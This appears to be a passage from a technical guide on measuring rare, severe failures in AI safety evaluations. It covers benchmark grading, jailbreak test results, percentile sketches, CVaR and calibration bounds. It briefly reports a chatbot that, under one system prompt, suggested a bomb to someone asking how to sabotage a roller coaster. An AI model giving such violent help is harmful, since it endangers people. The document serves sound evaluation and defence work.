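The scale is coarsest where violations are rare, because Very Good is by far the widest grade in relative terms. On the jailbreak test, one system graded Very Good can have 77 times as many violations as another, compared with three times as many for Good and twice as many for Fair.

The official test has about 12,000 prompts per language, or about 1,000 for each hazard if they are evenly spread. On indiscriminate weapons, a system with two violations and one with 120 would both be graded Very Good. A and B would also both be Very Good if a violation meant a score of 40 or more. If it meant a score of 100, both would be Excellent, because B's rate of five violations in 10,000 is half the maximum for the top grade. The test prompts are written to provoke violations, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

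MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists fifteen systems, four of them graded Very Good and none graded Excellent, the top grade. Most of the systems date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

MLCommons sets its grade boundaries relative to a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system can therefore drop a grade without changing when small open models get safer. The reference can also be weak. In one MLCommons report, the upper limit of Very Good for violent crimes is 22.8%, which implies that the reference violated the standard in 45.6% of its responses. A system that violated it in every response would have only 2.2 times the reference rate, which is Fair under the formula.

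A system's grade can also stay the same when its score changes. When Goel and colleagues tested 39 systems with jailbreaks, all of them scored worse than before, but four kept the same grade.

Errors by the judge make the grades even less certain. If the jailbreak judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of all acceptable responses, a system with no violations would be graded Fair. Yet three systems earned Very Good for their responses to the unaltered prompts, so the judge presumably makes far fewer mistakes on those responses than on the items used to test it. For the original benchmark, *AILuminate* warns that the margin of error from the judge alone can span several grades. The same judge also scores the reference system, so some of the error cancels out in the ratio. This doesn't help with the fixed 0.1% boundary for Excellent, which a system with no violations would miss if the judge wrongly flagged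 just 0.2% of its responses.

The case for grades is that many people have to make yes-or-no decisions without training in statistics. The AILuminate paper gives the examples of deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system. For these people, a grade that ignores small differences is easier to use than a percentage with a margin of error. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard alongside the overall one.

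Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their jailbreak grades don't assess risk. They point out that an attacker only has to succeed once, so any number of violations above zero could represent nearly the same risk. If so, the difference between 11 and 770 violations hardly matters for a determined attacker, who can try again, but users who come across violations by accident would do so 70 times as often with 770.

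Printing the number of violations next to the grade would serve both kinds of reader. The count still wouldn't show how bad the violations were, because the judge records only whether a response broke the rules. The AILuminate paper lists a graduated scale as a possible improvement for later versions. That would require building a judge that can rate severity reliably, and probably paying people to rate a sample of responses to check it against.

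## Percentiles and the compact data structures that store them

A percentile is the score that a given share of responses does not exceed. If a model's 99th percentile is 20, at least 99% of its responses scored 20 or lower. High percentiles describe the severe end of a distribution directly, without bins, but they show a tail only if the evaluator chooses percentiles high enough to reach it.

To compute a percentile, the evaluator sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The percentile for a share φ is the score in place φn, with the place rounded up to a whole number. With 10,000 responses, the 99.9th percentile is the score in place 9,990, which is the 11th worst if higher scores are worse.

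| Percentile | Place | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th | 9,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 95th | 9,500 | 10 | 20 |
| 99th | 9,900 | 20 | 20 |
| 99.5th | 9,950 | 20 | 40 |
| 99.9th | 9,990 | 40 | 40 |
| 99.95th | 9,995 | 40 | 40 |
| 99.99th | 9,999 | 40 | 100 |

The two models would look identical in a report that gave the 50th, 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. B's five scores of 100 are its five highest, so they appear only above the 99.95th percentile.

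The models also differ at the 95th and 99.5th percentiles, but those differences mean little. The 95th percentile is the 9,500th-lowest score, which is 10 for A and 20 for B because 9,500 of A's responses scored 10 or lower, against 9,495 of B's. When a judge uses few distinct scores, a small change usually leaves a percentile the same but occasionally makes it jump.

A percentile also doesn't reflect how bad the scores above it are. If the judge gave B's five worst responses 10,000 points each, B's 99.9th percentile would still be 40, although an average over the worst responses (CVaR) would rise steeply. The same property keeps a few wild errors by the judge from distorting a percentile.

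In small samples, the value of a percentile depends on the software. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 100, the rule above gives the tenth score, 100, as the 95th percentile. *DDSketch* (Masson, Rim and Lee, 2019) uses the score at place 1 + φ(n − 1), rounded down, which is the ninth score, 0. Many statistics packages interpolate between those two scores and return 55.

### Confidence intervals for percentiles

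The evaluator can put a confidence interval around a percentile without assuming any shape for the distribution. If the responses are independent, the number that score at or below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Masson and colleagues use the resulting formula in one of their proofs:

P(k-th lowest score ≤ true percentile) = Σ C(n, i) φⁱ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

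where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i responses out of n. The formula is exact when scores never tie, and ties can only make the interval more cautious. The evaluator uses it to find two places in the sorted list that have the true percentile between them with at least 95% probability.

For the 99.9th percentile of 10,000 responses, about ten should lie above the true value, and the number that do is between 4 and 17 with a probability of about 97.5%. The interval therefore runs from the 18th worst score to the 4th worst. Both scores are 40 for A, but they are 40 and 100 for B, so the intervals differ even though the percentile estimates are the same.

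In a sample of 10,000 responses, only one is expected to lie above the true 99.99th percentile, and there is a 37% chance that none does. The worst score in the sample may therefore be too low to serve as an upper limit, so A's value of 40 has no valid upper limit at 95% confidence. Setting one would take about 30,000 responses. All these intervals would be too narrow if the sample included repeated responses to the same prompts, because such responses aren't independent.

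### Why approximate at all

For a test of 10,000 responses, the best method is to keep every score. At 8 bytes each, the scores take up 80 kilobytes, and every percentile is exact. Keeping every score is harder when a classifier scores live traffic. A billion scores a day take up 8 gigabytes, usually spread over many machines, and the operator may want percentiles by hour, country and model version.

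*Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests* (Dunning and Ertl, 2019) cites a 1980 result by Munro and Paterson that computing an exact percentile in a single pass takes memory proportional to the number of scores. Engineers therefore use sketches, small data structures that give approximate percentiles. Masson and colleagues built theirs for Datadog, a software-monitoring company. Some Datadog customers have a single service that produces more than 10 million measurements a second.

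Many severity scales don't need a sketch even then, because one counter per level gives exact percentiles however many responses arrive. A judge with ten levels needs ten counters, and a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 needs 101. Gupta, Singhal and Wu (2024) note that the best-known sketches are optimal only among methods that do nothing but compare items, although most typical applications involve integers. Sketches are useful for scores with many possible values, such as a classifier's decimals or the number of tokens in a runaway response. Counters would also work for models A and B, which serve as examples here because their small numbers make the sketches' errors easy to follow.

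### KLL and uniform rank error

The rank of a score y, written R(y), is the number of responses that score y or lower. The KLL sketch, which Karnin, Lang and Liberty (2016) introduced in *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams*, estimates it with the guarantee

|estimated R(y) − R(y)| ≤ εn, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The user chooses the error ε and the failure probability δ. The permitted error is the same number of places everywhere in the distribution.

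KLL stores scores in a series of buffers. When a buffer is full, the algorithm sorts it, flips a coin, and keeps either the scores in odd positions or those in even positions. Each surviving score moves to the next buffer and counts for twice as many responses as before. Suppose a buffer holds the scores 0, 0, 10, 20, 40 and 100. The algorithm keeps either 0, 10 and 40 or 0, 20 and 100, so it counts the single response at 100 either twice or not at all. The errors average out to zero over many coin flips, but in any one run a rare score may vanish.

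The memory needed is proportional to

(1/ε) × (log log(1/δ))²,

which doesn't depend on the number of responses. A variant saves one of the two log log factors by replacing the last few buffers with an older kind of sketch, but nobody knows how to merge that older kind reliably.

With ε at 1%, the permitted error on 10,000 responses is 100 places. Model B's 99.9th percentile is the score in place 9,990, but the guarantee allows any score from place 9,890 to the end of the list, which means anything from 20 to 100. KLL's default setting in the ExDataSketch library has a rank error of about 0.83%, or 83 places, and the possible answers are the same.

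A smaller ε would help, but the five worst responses are only 0.05% of the total. The library's rule of thumb is that the error equals 1.65 divided by the size setting k, so an error of 0.05% requires a k of 3,300. Karnin and colleagues' buffers hold up to about 3 × k scores, so the sketch would need room for about 9,900 scores to summarise 10,000. The same sketch would save a great deal of memory for ten million responses, but a tail of one in a million would again be smaller than its error.

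### ReqSketch and error counted from one end

Cormode, Karnin and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles*, make the permitted error shrink towards one end of the distribution. In their sketch, known as ReqSketch, the error is at most εR(y) instead of εn, so it is smallest for the lowest scores. Reversing the sort order moves the accuracy to the severe end. If T(y) is the number of responses that score y or higher, the guarantee becomes

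|estimated T(y) − T(y)| ≤ εT(y), with probability at least 1 − δ.

T(y)/n is the fraction of the sample that exceeds y, so a sketch with ε = 1% estimates the failure rate at any chosen threshold to within 1% of its value.

For B, T(100) is 5, so the permitted error is 0.05 of a response, and because the count is a whole number, it must be exact. In general, a sketch with this guarantee must keep all of the 1/ε worst scores (100 when ε is 1%), roughly every second score among the next 200, every fourth among the next 400, and so on. B's 99.9th percentile is the 11th worst score, which is well within the scores kept in full, so the sketch returns 40. For the 99.99th percentile, it returns 100.

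ReqSketch achieves this by changing KLL's buffers. When a buffer is full, the algorithm thins out only the mildest scores and leaves the more severe half intact. The number of scores it thins out varies between rounds on a fixed schedule, which takes less memory than always thinning out half the buffer.

The memory needed is proportional to

(1/ε) × log(εn)^1.5 × √log(1/δ).

Unlike KLL's size, ReqSketch's grows with the number of responses, though slowly. With ε at 1%, the pattern of keeping every score, then every second, then every fourth, and so on retains about 660 of 10,000 scores and about 2,300 of a billion. ReqSketch needs somewhat more.

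The sort direction matters because an engineer who leaves the order as it is gets exact counts of the most harmless responses. The permitted error at place 9,990 is then 1% of 9,990, or 99.9 places, which is no better than KLL's.

### Clusters in the t-digest

The t-digest of Dunning and Ertl groups neighbouring scores into clusters and stores only each cluster's mean and the number of scores in it. Clusters near either end of the distribution have to be small, while those in the middle can be large. One common rule uses the function

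h(q) = (D / 2π) × arcsin(2q − 1),

where q is a position in the sorted list, from 0 to 1, and D is a setting that controls the size of the digest. A cluster that stretches from q₁ to q₂ must satisfy h(q₂) − h(q₁) ≤ 1, unless it contains a single score. The function is steep near 0 and 1, so clusters there can cover only a tiny share of the data. With D set to 100 and 10,000 responses, a cluster in the middle can hold about 314 responses and the last one at most nine. A fully merged digest has at most D clusters, however many responses it summarises.

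The t-digest's error in rank is typically about proportional to q(1 − q), so it shrinks towards both ends and the user doesn't have to choose one. This isn't guaranteed, however. In *Theory meets Practice at the Median*, Cormode, Mishra and colleagues (2021) constructed data that make the error almost arbitrarily large. They also found large errors on ordinary random samples from some extreme distributions. One test used about a million random numbers with magnitudes from 10⁻³⁰² to 10³⁰². Around the 80th percentile, one version of the t-digest, using about 2.5 kilobytes, was off by nearly 30 percentage points, compared with about 20 for simply returning the largest number in the data.

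Severity scores don't span 600 orders of magnitude. When Cormode, Mishra and colleagues limited the numbers to a range of about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the t-digest was clearly the better of the two. They still recommend it for most realistic data.

Averaging is a more likely problem with severity scores. If Model B's last cluster is full, it can hold the five responses at 100 and four of those at 40. The digest then stores nine responses with a mean of 73.3, a score that none of B's responses received. A larger D reduces the problem by making the last clusters smaller. Storing the highest score separately takes almost no extra memory and shows that at least one response reached 100.

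### DDSketch and error in the score itself

The three sketches so far limit or try to limit the error in a response's place. Masson and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target when scores rise steeply near the top. In their data on two million web requests, a sketch with a rank error of half a percentage point could return anything between the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles when asked for the 99th. That meant anywhere from 2 to 20 seconds. Their DDSketch instead limits the error in the value:

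|returned score − true percentile| ≤ α × true percentile.

The sketch is a histogram whose bins widen in proportion to the scores. With γ = (1 + α)/(1 − α), bin i holds an exact count of the scores above γⁱ⁻¹ and up to γⁱ, and the sketch returns 2γⁱ/(γ + 1) for any score in the bin. If α is 1%, each bin's upper edge is about 2% higher than its lower edge. A separate counter records the zeros, because zero has no logarithm. The sketch estimates B's 99.9th percentile as about 40.05 and its 99.99th as about 100.5.

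The algorithm stores one counter for each bin that contains a response. Scores from 1 to 100 need at most about 230 bins when α is 1%. If the number of bins reaches a preset limit, the algorithm merges the lowest ones, so it loses detail about harmless responses first. The number of bins rarely reaches the limit in practice. Masson and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 bins, added ten billion values from a distribution with a very heavy tail, and used about 900 bins.

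The guarantee is useful only if a percentage of a score is meaningful. Cormode, Karnin and colleagues object that adding a constant to every score changes the result. If a judge's scale ran from 1,000 to 1,100 instead of from 0 to 100, a 1% error would be at least 10 points. ReqSketch and KLL only compare scores, so they would give the same answers on either scale.

Classifier scores that cluster just below 1 cause the same difficulty. The values 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 1%, so DDSketch may not separate them when α is 1%. Converting each score s to the odds s/(1 − s) turns them into 99 and 999, which are far apart. The odds also increase with severity, so DDSketch still merges the mildest bins first.

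The four sketches compare as follows, leaving out constant factors in the memory:

| Sketch | Largest error | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| KLL | εn places | (1/ε) × (log log(1/δ))² |
| ReqSketch, reversed | ε times the number of responses at least as severe | (1/ε) × log(εn)^1.5 × √log(1/δ) |
| t-digest | no general limit; usually small at both ends | at most D clusters |
| DDSketch | α times the score | one counter per occupied bin, up to a limit |

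ReqSketch is the safest default for severity scores because it keeps percentile estimates accurate among the worst responses, whatever scale the scores use. DDSketch is simpler and suits quantities such as token counts, where ratios are meaningful.

### Merging batches

An evaluator who runs a test on twenty machines has twenty sets of scores. The overall mean is the sum of all the scores divided by the total number of responses, so it can be computed from each machine's totals, but percentiles can't be combined this way. Suppose one batch has 9,000 responses, all scored 0, and a second has 1,000, of which 950 scored 0 and 50 scored 100. Their 99th percentiles are 0 and 100, which average to 50, or to 10 if weighted by batch size. The 99th percentile of the pooled data is 0, because 9,950 of the 10,000 responses scored 0.

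Averaging percentiles can also make a model look safer than it is. The 99.6th percentiles of the two batches are again 0 and 100, so their averages are the same as before, but the pooled 99.6th percentile is 100. The batch sizes and both percentiles aren't enough to calculate the pooled percentile, because it depends on how many responses in each batch score above the same value.

A mergeable sketch solves this. Karnin and colleagues call a sketch mergeable if combining the sketches of two batches gives an error no larger than a single sketch of all the data would have. DDSketch is the simplest to merge. Its bin edges don't depend on the data, so two sketches with the same α can be merged by adding the counts in matching bins. KLL joins buffers that have the same weight per score, then thins out any that are too full. ReqSketch does the same, but also combines the two records of how far each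 buffer had got in its thinning schedule.

Merging two t-digests involves sorting all their clusters together and joining neighbours where the size rule allows. The clusters may then overlap, which Dunning and Ertl say makes rigorous error bounds difficult to calculate, though the merged digests remain accurate in practice. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) merges t-digests in a method for attaching reliable margins of error to predictions when the data are stored in several places.

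Because sketches can be merged, an evaluator can also build one for each language and kind of request, read percentiles from any of them, and merge them for the overall figure. The merged percentile can hide a small group with bad results, as a pooled average can, but the evaluator can still check the separate sketches.

### Recent work on mergeable tail sketches

ReqSketch is mergeable and most accurate at one end of the distribution. However, it uses more memory than the theoretical minimum, which is proportional to (1/ε) × log(εn), and the proof that it can be merged is very complicated. In 2025 Gribelyuk, Sawettamalya, Wu and Yu came close to the minimum, but their algorithm has no merge operation.

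*Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors* (Domes and Veselý, 2025) changes the rule for which scores to thin out of a buffer. In ReqSketch, the rule depends on how many times the buffer has been thinned before, and this history differs between two buffers about to be merged. The new method ties the record of past thinning to the scores themselves, so it carries over in a merge. This keeps ReqSketch's general memory bound and makes the proof much simpler. When every merge joins sketches of similar size, the memory needed is close to the minimum.

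Their follow-up gets close to the minimum for merges in any order. For a fixed failure probability, the memory in Domes and Veselý (2026), *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, is proportional to

(1/ε) × log(εn) × (log(1/ε) + log log(εn)).

This is an improvement for extremely large n, but not obviously for realistic values. With a billion responses and ε at 1%, the last factor is about 11, and ReqSketch's corresponding factor, √log(εn), is about 5. The formulas leave out constants, so this comparison doesn't show which sketch is smaller in practice.

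The early experiments are more relevant to an evaluator. On streams of up to a billion items, the new sketch had about the same error as ReqSketch when one machine processed everything, and about half the error when the researchers merged sketches of similar size. The code is a proof of concept of under 300 lines. The researchers expect it to beat ReqSketch after tuning but haven't shown that it does. They also found a gap in the original analysis of ReqSketch's failure probability, but say it can be fixed. ReqSketch is the practical choice for now because the open-source Apache DataSketches library already has a production version.

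### The response behind the score

None of these sketches stores the responses. DDSketch stores counts, the t-digest stores means and counts, and KLL and ReqSketch keep a selection of the original scores. An evaluator who learns from a sketch that five responses scored 100 can't read them, check whether the judge made a mistake, or find out whether they all came from one prompt.

KLL and ReqSketch can at least store a pointer to a response alongside its score, because they work on any items that can be ordered. If each item is a score followed by the response's ID, a reversed ReqSketch with ε at 1% will hold the IDs of the 100 worst responses. The pointers are only useful if the texts still exist, so the system has to save the worst transcripts as they arrive, which for Model B means saving five.

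## Averages over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst X% of scores, for a chosen X. Unlike a percentile, it rises when any of those scores rises. The name comes from finance, where analysts also use value at risk (VaR), a high percentile of the losses.

### Value at risk and CVaR

If the worst cases make up a fraction s of the scores, VaR is the score at the 1 − s quantile, and CVaR is the average of the scores in that worst fraction. Most papers label both by β = 1 − s, so "CVaR at 0.99" means the average over the worst 1%.

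The plain estimator sorts the n scores and averages the worst sn of them, where s is the share of interest. For the worst 1% of 10,000 responses, it averages 100 scores. Model A's worst 100 are 50 scores of 40 and 50 scores of 20, which average 30. Model B's are five scores of 100, 50 scores of 40 and 45 scores of 20, which average 34. Both models have a VaR of 20 at this share.

Many descriptions define CVaR more loosely as the average of the scores above the VaR, which gives the wrong result when scores tie at the VaR. B has 55 responses above 20, averaging 45.5, and 505 at 20 or above, averaging 22.8. Neither average covers exactly the worst 1%, because the 1% boundary falls among the 450 responses that score exactly 20.

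Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that handles ties correctly:

CVaR = minimum over c of [ c + (1/s) × average of max(score − c, 0) ].

The average runs over all n responses. Raising c by one point adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by the share of responses above c, divided by s. The total therefore falls as long as that share is greater than s, and the minimum is at the VaR. For B, with c at 20, five responses exceed c by 80 and 50 exceed it by 20. The excess totals 1,400 points over 10,000 responses, or 0.14 each. Dividing by 0.01 gives 14, and adding c gives 34. The result is higher with c at 10 (74.5) or at 40 (43).

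Sorting is easier for a finished test. The formula is most useful in training, where a developer can adjust c and the model together to lower the CVaR.

### Choosing the share

The choice of share largely decides whether CVaR reveals B's tail:

| Worst share | Responses averaged | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Standard error, A | Standard error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 10,000 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
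| 20% | 2,000 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16.00 | 16.45 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 34 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 13.4 |

The worst 20% of responses includes every one that scored above zero, so CVaR at that share is five times the mean. At 1%, B's five scores of 100 replace five scores of 20, which raises the average over those 100 responses by 4 points. B's scores of 100 make up half of the scores being averaged only at 0.1%.

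Real toxicity scores can have the same problem. In a pilot by Zhou with 2,000 prompts, the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-3B's completions was 0.0027 and the CVaR over the worst tenth was 0.0206, so that tenth contributed about three quarters of the total toxicity. Zhou also ran the model with three levels of noise added to its inputs, and the four runs ranked in the same order by mean and by CVaR. CVaR over a share this wide gives little information beyond the mean.

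A smaller share makes the estimate less certain. The standard errors in the table come from a formula by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. It first raises every score below the VaR to the VaR, then computes

standard error = (1/s) × standard deviation of the raised scores / √n.

Because of the factor 1/s, the variance contains 1/s². Raising the low scores partly offsets this by reducing the spread, but B's standard error still grows about sixfold each time the share shrinks from 10% to 1% and from 1% to 0.1%. If someone repeated the test of B, the number of responses at 100 would be between one and nine about 96% of the time, and the CVaR over the worst 0.1% would then be between 46 and 94.

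At 1%, the 4-point gap between the models is only 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. At 0.1%, the gap is 30 points and B's standard error is 13.4, which is somewhat better evidence of a difference. A's standard error is zero only because all ten of its worst responses scored 40, and it doesn't reflect any worse responses that the test may have missed.

A test of B with only 1,000 responses would have a single response in its worst 0.1%, so the CVaR would be 40 in about 60% of such tests and 100 in most of the rest. Its average over many tests would be about 64 instead of 70, so small samples also tend to make the tail look milder than it is.

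An evaluator should therefore fix the share of worst scores to average before seeing the scores, and make it small enough that the failures of concern would make up much of it. Reporting two or three shares takes little extra work. For a large stream of scores, a reversed ReqSketch with an error of 1% keeps all of the 100 worst scores, enough to compute an exact CVaR over the worst 1% of 10,000 responses.

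Developers who train models on CVaR also have to choose what share of outcomes counts as the worst. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, which trains a model to do better on its worst outcomes but fixes the share in advance. The paper's method trains one model for many shares, and the operator chooses how cautious the model should be each time they use it.

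### Score scales and judge errors

An average is only meaningful if the distances between scores are meaningful, but many judges are only good at ordering responses. Chen and colleagues point out that the reward scores used to train chat models capture which of two answers people prefer, but not by how much. They also note that a text with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be unacceptable in a workplace but fine in a study of history.

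Stretching one part of the scoring scale can change how CVaR ranks two models. Suppose one model's ten worst responses all score 60, while another's include one at 100 and nine at 50. Their CVaRs are 60 and 55. If the judge's designers raise the top level from 100 to 200, the CVaRs become 60 and 65, although the responses are the same. Percentiles don't have this problem, because stretching the scale changes a percentile's value but not which response it refers to.

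The comparison between A and B doesn't depend on the scale in this way at small shares. If we sort each model's worst 1,000 responses by score, B's score is at least as high as A's at every rank. B's CVaR over the worst 10%, or any smaller share, will therefore be at least as high as A's on any scale that keeps the order of the levels. An evaluator can check this for any pair of models before arguing about the scale.

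Judge errors are a more practical worry, because the average covers very few responses when the share is small. If the judge wrongly scored five of A's harmless responses 100, an error rate of one in 2,000, A's CVaR over the worst 0.1% would rise from 40 to 70, the same as B's. Reading the ten responses in the average would expose these errors, but it wouldn't reveal a severe response that the judge had scored as harmless. If the judge missed one of B's five severe responses in this way, B's CVaR would fall from 70 to 64.

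### Stochastic dominance

An evaluator can avoid choosing a share by comparing the two models at every share at once. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and use two versions of it. In terms of severity:

- A model has first-order dominance over another if its score is no higher at any percentile, and lower at some.
- It has second-order dominance if its CVaR is no higher for any worst share, and lower for some.

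First-order dominance implies second-order dominance and is the stronger result for a decision, because everyone who prefers less severe responses will prefer the dominant model, however they space the severity scale. Second-order dominance guarantees this agreement only among people who are averse to risk, meaning those who think each further point on the scale does at least as much harm as the one before.

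Neither A nor B first-order dominates the other. B's worst scores are higher, but between the 80th and 80.45th percentiles A scores 10 and B scores 0. A does second-order dominate B, because its CVaR is lower for every share below 20% and equal at 20% and above. Their means are equal, so they differ only in how the harm is spread. Someone who thinks a score of 100 is only five times as bad as a score of 10 could still reasonably prefer B.

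CVaR always agrees with second-order dominance, whatever share of cases it averages over, but the standard deviation may not. A rule that rewards a high mean and penalises a high standard deviation can therefore choose a model that every risk-averse person would reject.

### Ranking language models by their tails

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to language models. The work first appeared in 2023 and covers models that are now several generations old, such as Llama 2 and Flan-T5, but the method doesn't depend on those models.

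With real data, one model rarely dominates another completely, so the researchers measure how far a model falls short of that. For second-order dominance, they plot each model's cumulative total of its worst scores and square the gap between the two curves at every point. The violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap from points where the supposedly better model is worse. It is 0 when that model dominates completely, as A does B, and 1 when the other model does.

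To rank many models, the method averages each one's violation ratios against all the others and puts the lowest average first. It resamples the data 1,000 times to estimate the random error, then tests every pair of models at a significance level of 5% divided by the number of pairs. The final ranking orders the models by how many of these tests each one wins.

The main experiment used Mix-Instruct, a collection of 5,000 test instructions with answers from twelve models. Each answer had scores on eight automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer. The researchers combined these into one score, which they call a portfolio, and compared their ranking of the models with one based on mean win rate. Mean win rate measures how often a model beats the others but not by how much, so a model can do well on it despite some terrible answers.

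| Model | Mean win rate | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Flan-T5 drops from sixth place to last. Most of the drop already appears with first-order dominance, which compares whole distributions without giving extra weight to the tail. The drop therefore seems to come more from taking the margins into account than from focusing on the worst answers.

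The researchers compared their ranking with one based on ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers and found fairly good agreement, between 0.7 and 0.75 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. Because both rankings used second-order dominance, the agreement is better evidence that the eight measures can stand in for ChatGPT than that second-order dominance is the right way to rank models.

In a second experiment, five models completed about 20,000 toxic and harmless prompts ten times each, and a classifier rated the completions on six kinds of toxicity. On the combined prompts, second-order dominance, which gives more weight to the tail, ranked the models the same way as first-order dominance.

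To put the eight measures on a common scale, the portfolio replaces each score with the share of all the models' answers that did no better. This discards the distances between scores, which is a drawback for safety scores. If we pool the 20,000 responses of A and B and convert their severity scores in the same way, a 0 becomes 1, a 10 becomes 0.198, a 40 becomes 0.005 and a 100 becomes 0.0003. Going from 10 to 0 now counts about 160 times as much as going from 100 to 40. B's 45 extra harmless responses therefore easily outweigh its five worst ones, and the method ranks B above A.

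The same test ranks A above B when applied directly to the severity scores. Nitsure and colleagues also tried a version that ranks the models on each measure separately and then merges the rankings. The two versions agreed closely on Mix-Instruct, with a score of 0.85 on the same measure of agreement. Ranking on each measure separately is safer for rare and severe failures because it keeps the original scores.

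In a later study, Zhou looked for pairs of models with nearly the same mean and the same CVaR over the worst tenth but a different tail index, which describes how slowly a tail falls off. Zhou allowed twice as large a difference in CVaR as in the mean, because CVaR estimates vary more from sample to sample.

### Bounds from a calibration set

All the figures so far describe a sample. Before releasing a model, a developer may want a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, the CVaR in use will be at most 50". Three related methods compute such a bound from a calibration set, a set of scored responses set aside for this purpose.

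These bounds all assume that the calibration data and the deployment data are independent draws from the same distribution. Some related methods need only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which shuffling the two sets of data together wouldn't change their probabilities. No bound from a calibration set covers unplanned differences between the test and the live product, like those that made Williams and colleagues' forecast of calculator hacking too low.

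Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, proposed the most general of the three. The inputs are n scores, the highest score the scale allows, and an accepted failure probability δ, usually 5%. The method then takes these steps:

1. Sort the scores.
2. For each score in the list, calculate the smallest share of all future responses that could plausibly score that low or lower. These limits have to hold for the whole list at once with probability 1 − δ.
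3. Build the most pessimistic distribution that fits the limits. Any share left over above the highest observed score goes to the maximum of the scale.
4. Compute the CVaR, or any other weighted average of percentiles, from that distribution.

The result is an upper bound on the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the distribution. The guarantee still holds if an auditor later asks for a different percentile or share, because the limits cover the whole distribution. To compare m models, the evaluator divides δ by m.

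The limits in step 2 can be much too loose for tails. The simplest ones, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, use the same margin everywhere. With 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The limits then allow for 1.2% of responses at 100, so the bound on the CVaR over the worst 1% is 100 for every model, including A and B. Snell and colleagues prefer limits based on the Berk–Jones test, which are tighter near the ends of the distribution. They also developed a version that leaves out the lower percentiles, which CVaR doesn't use, to get tighter limits on the rest.

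Their main experiment wasn't about language models. An image classifier had to list the objects in photographs from the MS-COCO collection, and the method chose how confident it had to be before listing one. Losses ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times. These are the average results for the CVaR over the worst 10% of photographs, with the best bound on the mean for comparison:

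| Measure and method | Guaranteed at most | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, best method | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| CVaR, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| CVaR, Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| CVaR, shortened Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

Even the best bound on the CVaR is about twice the actual value, while the bound on the mean is only 15% too high. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) likewise criticises this approach for often overestimating the risk. An overestimate is safe, but it can lead a developer to restrict or reject a model that would have met the target.

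Some of the pessimism is unavoidable, however. A had no response at 100, but the true rate of such responses could still be as high as about three in 10,000. At that rate, the CVaR over its worst 0.1% would be 58, compared with 40 in the sample. Step 3 allows for responses that the test never produced, but only because the scale stops at 100. If severity had no maximum, as with the length of a runaway response, there would be no finite bound.

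### Choosing a system prompt

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used these bounds to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The developer supplies a list of candidate prompts, a calibration set of user queries, a way of scoring responses from 0 to 1, a risk measure and the highest acceptable risk. The method generates responses under each candidate, calculates a bound on its risk, and keeps the prompts whose bound is below the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it keeps meets the limit. The developer can then choose the most helpful of them using the same data. If no prompt qualifies, the model needs more work before release.

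In the main test, the researchers tried 20 system prompts with Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 user queries. They required, with 95% confidence, that toxicity at the 92.5th percentile be at most 0.05. On new queries, the prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded this limit, while the best prompt the method had approved stayed within it. Under the rejected prompt, the response at the 92.5th percentile suggested a bomb to someone who asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. Under the approved prompt, the model refused the same request.

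This test bounded a percentile rather than a CVaR, though the method can bound either. A chatbot could give the most toxic possible answer 7% of the time and still pass. Zollo and colleagues suggest bounding more extreme percentiles in future work.

They also tried to relax the assumption that the calibration queries resemble those in deployment. They had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary queries, and 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. They then kept each ordinary query with a probability that depended on how much it resembled the hostile ones, and calculated a bound from those they kept, with an allowance for the classifier's errors.

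The bounds were meant to cover the median toxicity on hostile queries, which was 0.00083. A bound that ignored the difference between the queries was too low, at 0.00078. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but was almost 19 times the actual value. The median is also the easiest part of the distribution to bound, and a tail measure would need far more data. The correction works only if the developer already has a sample of the new queries and the model responds to a given query in the same way in both settings. It doesn't protect against attacks that nobody has collected yet.

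### Calibrating against human ratings

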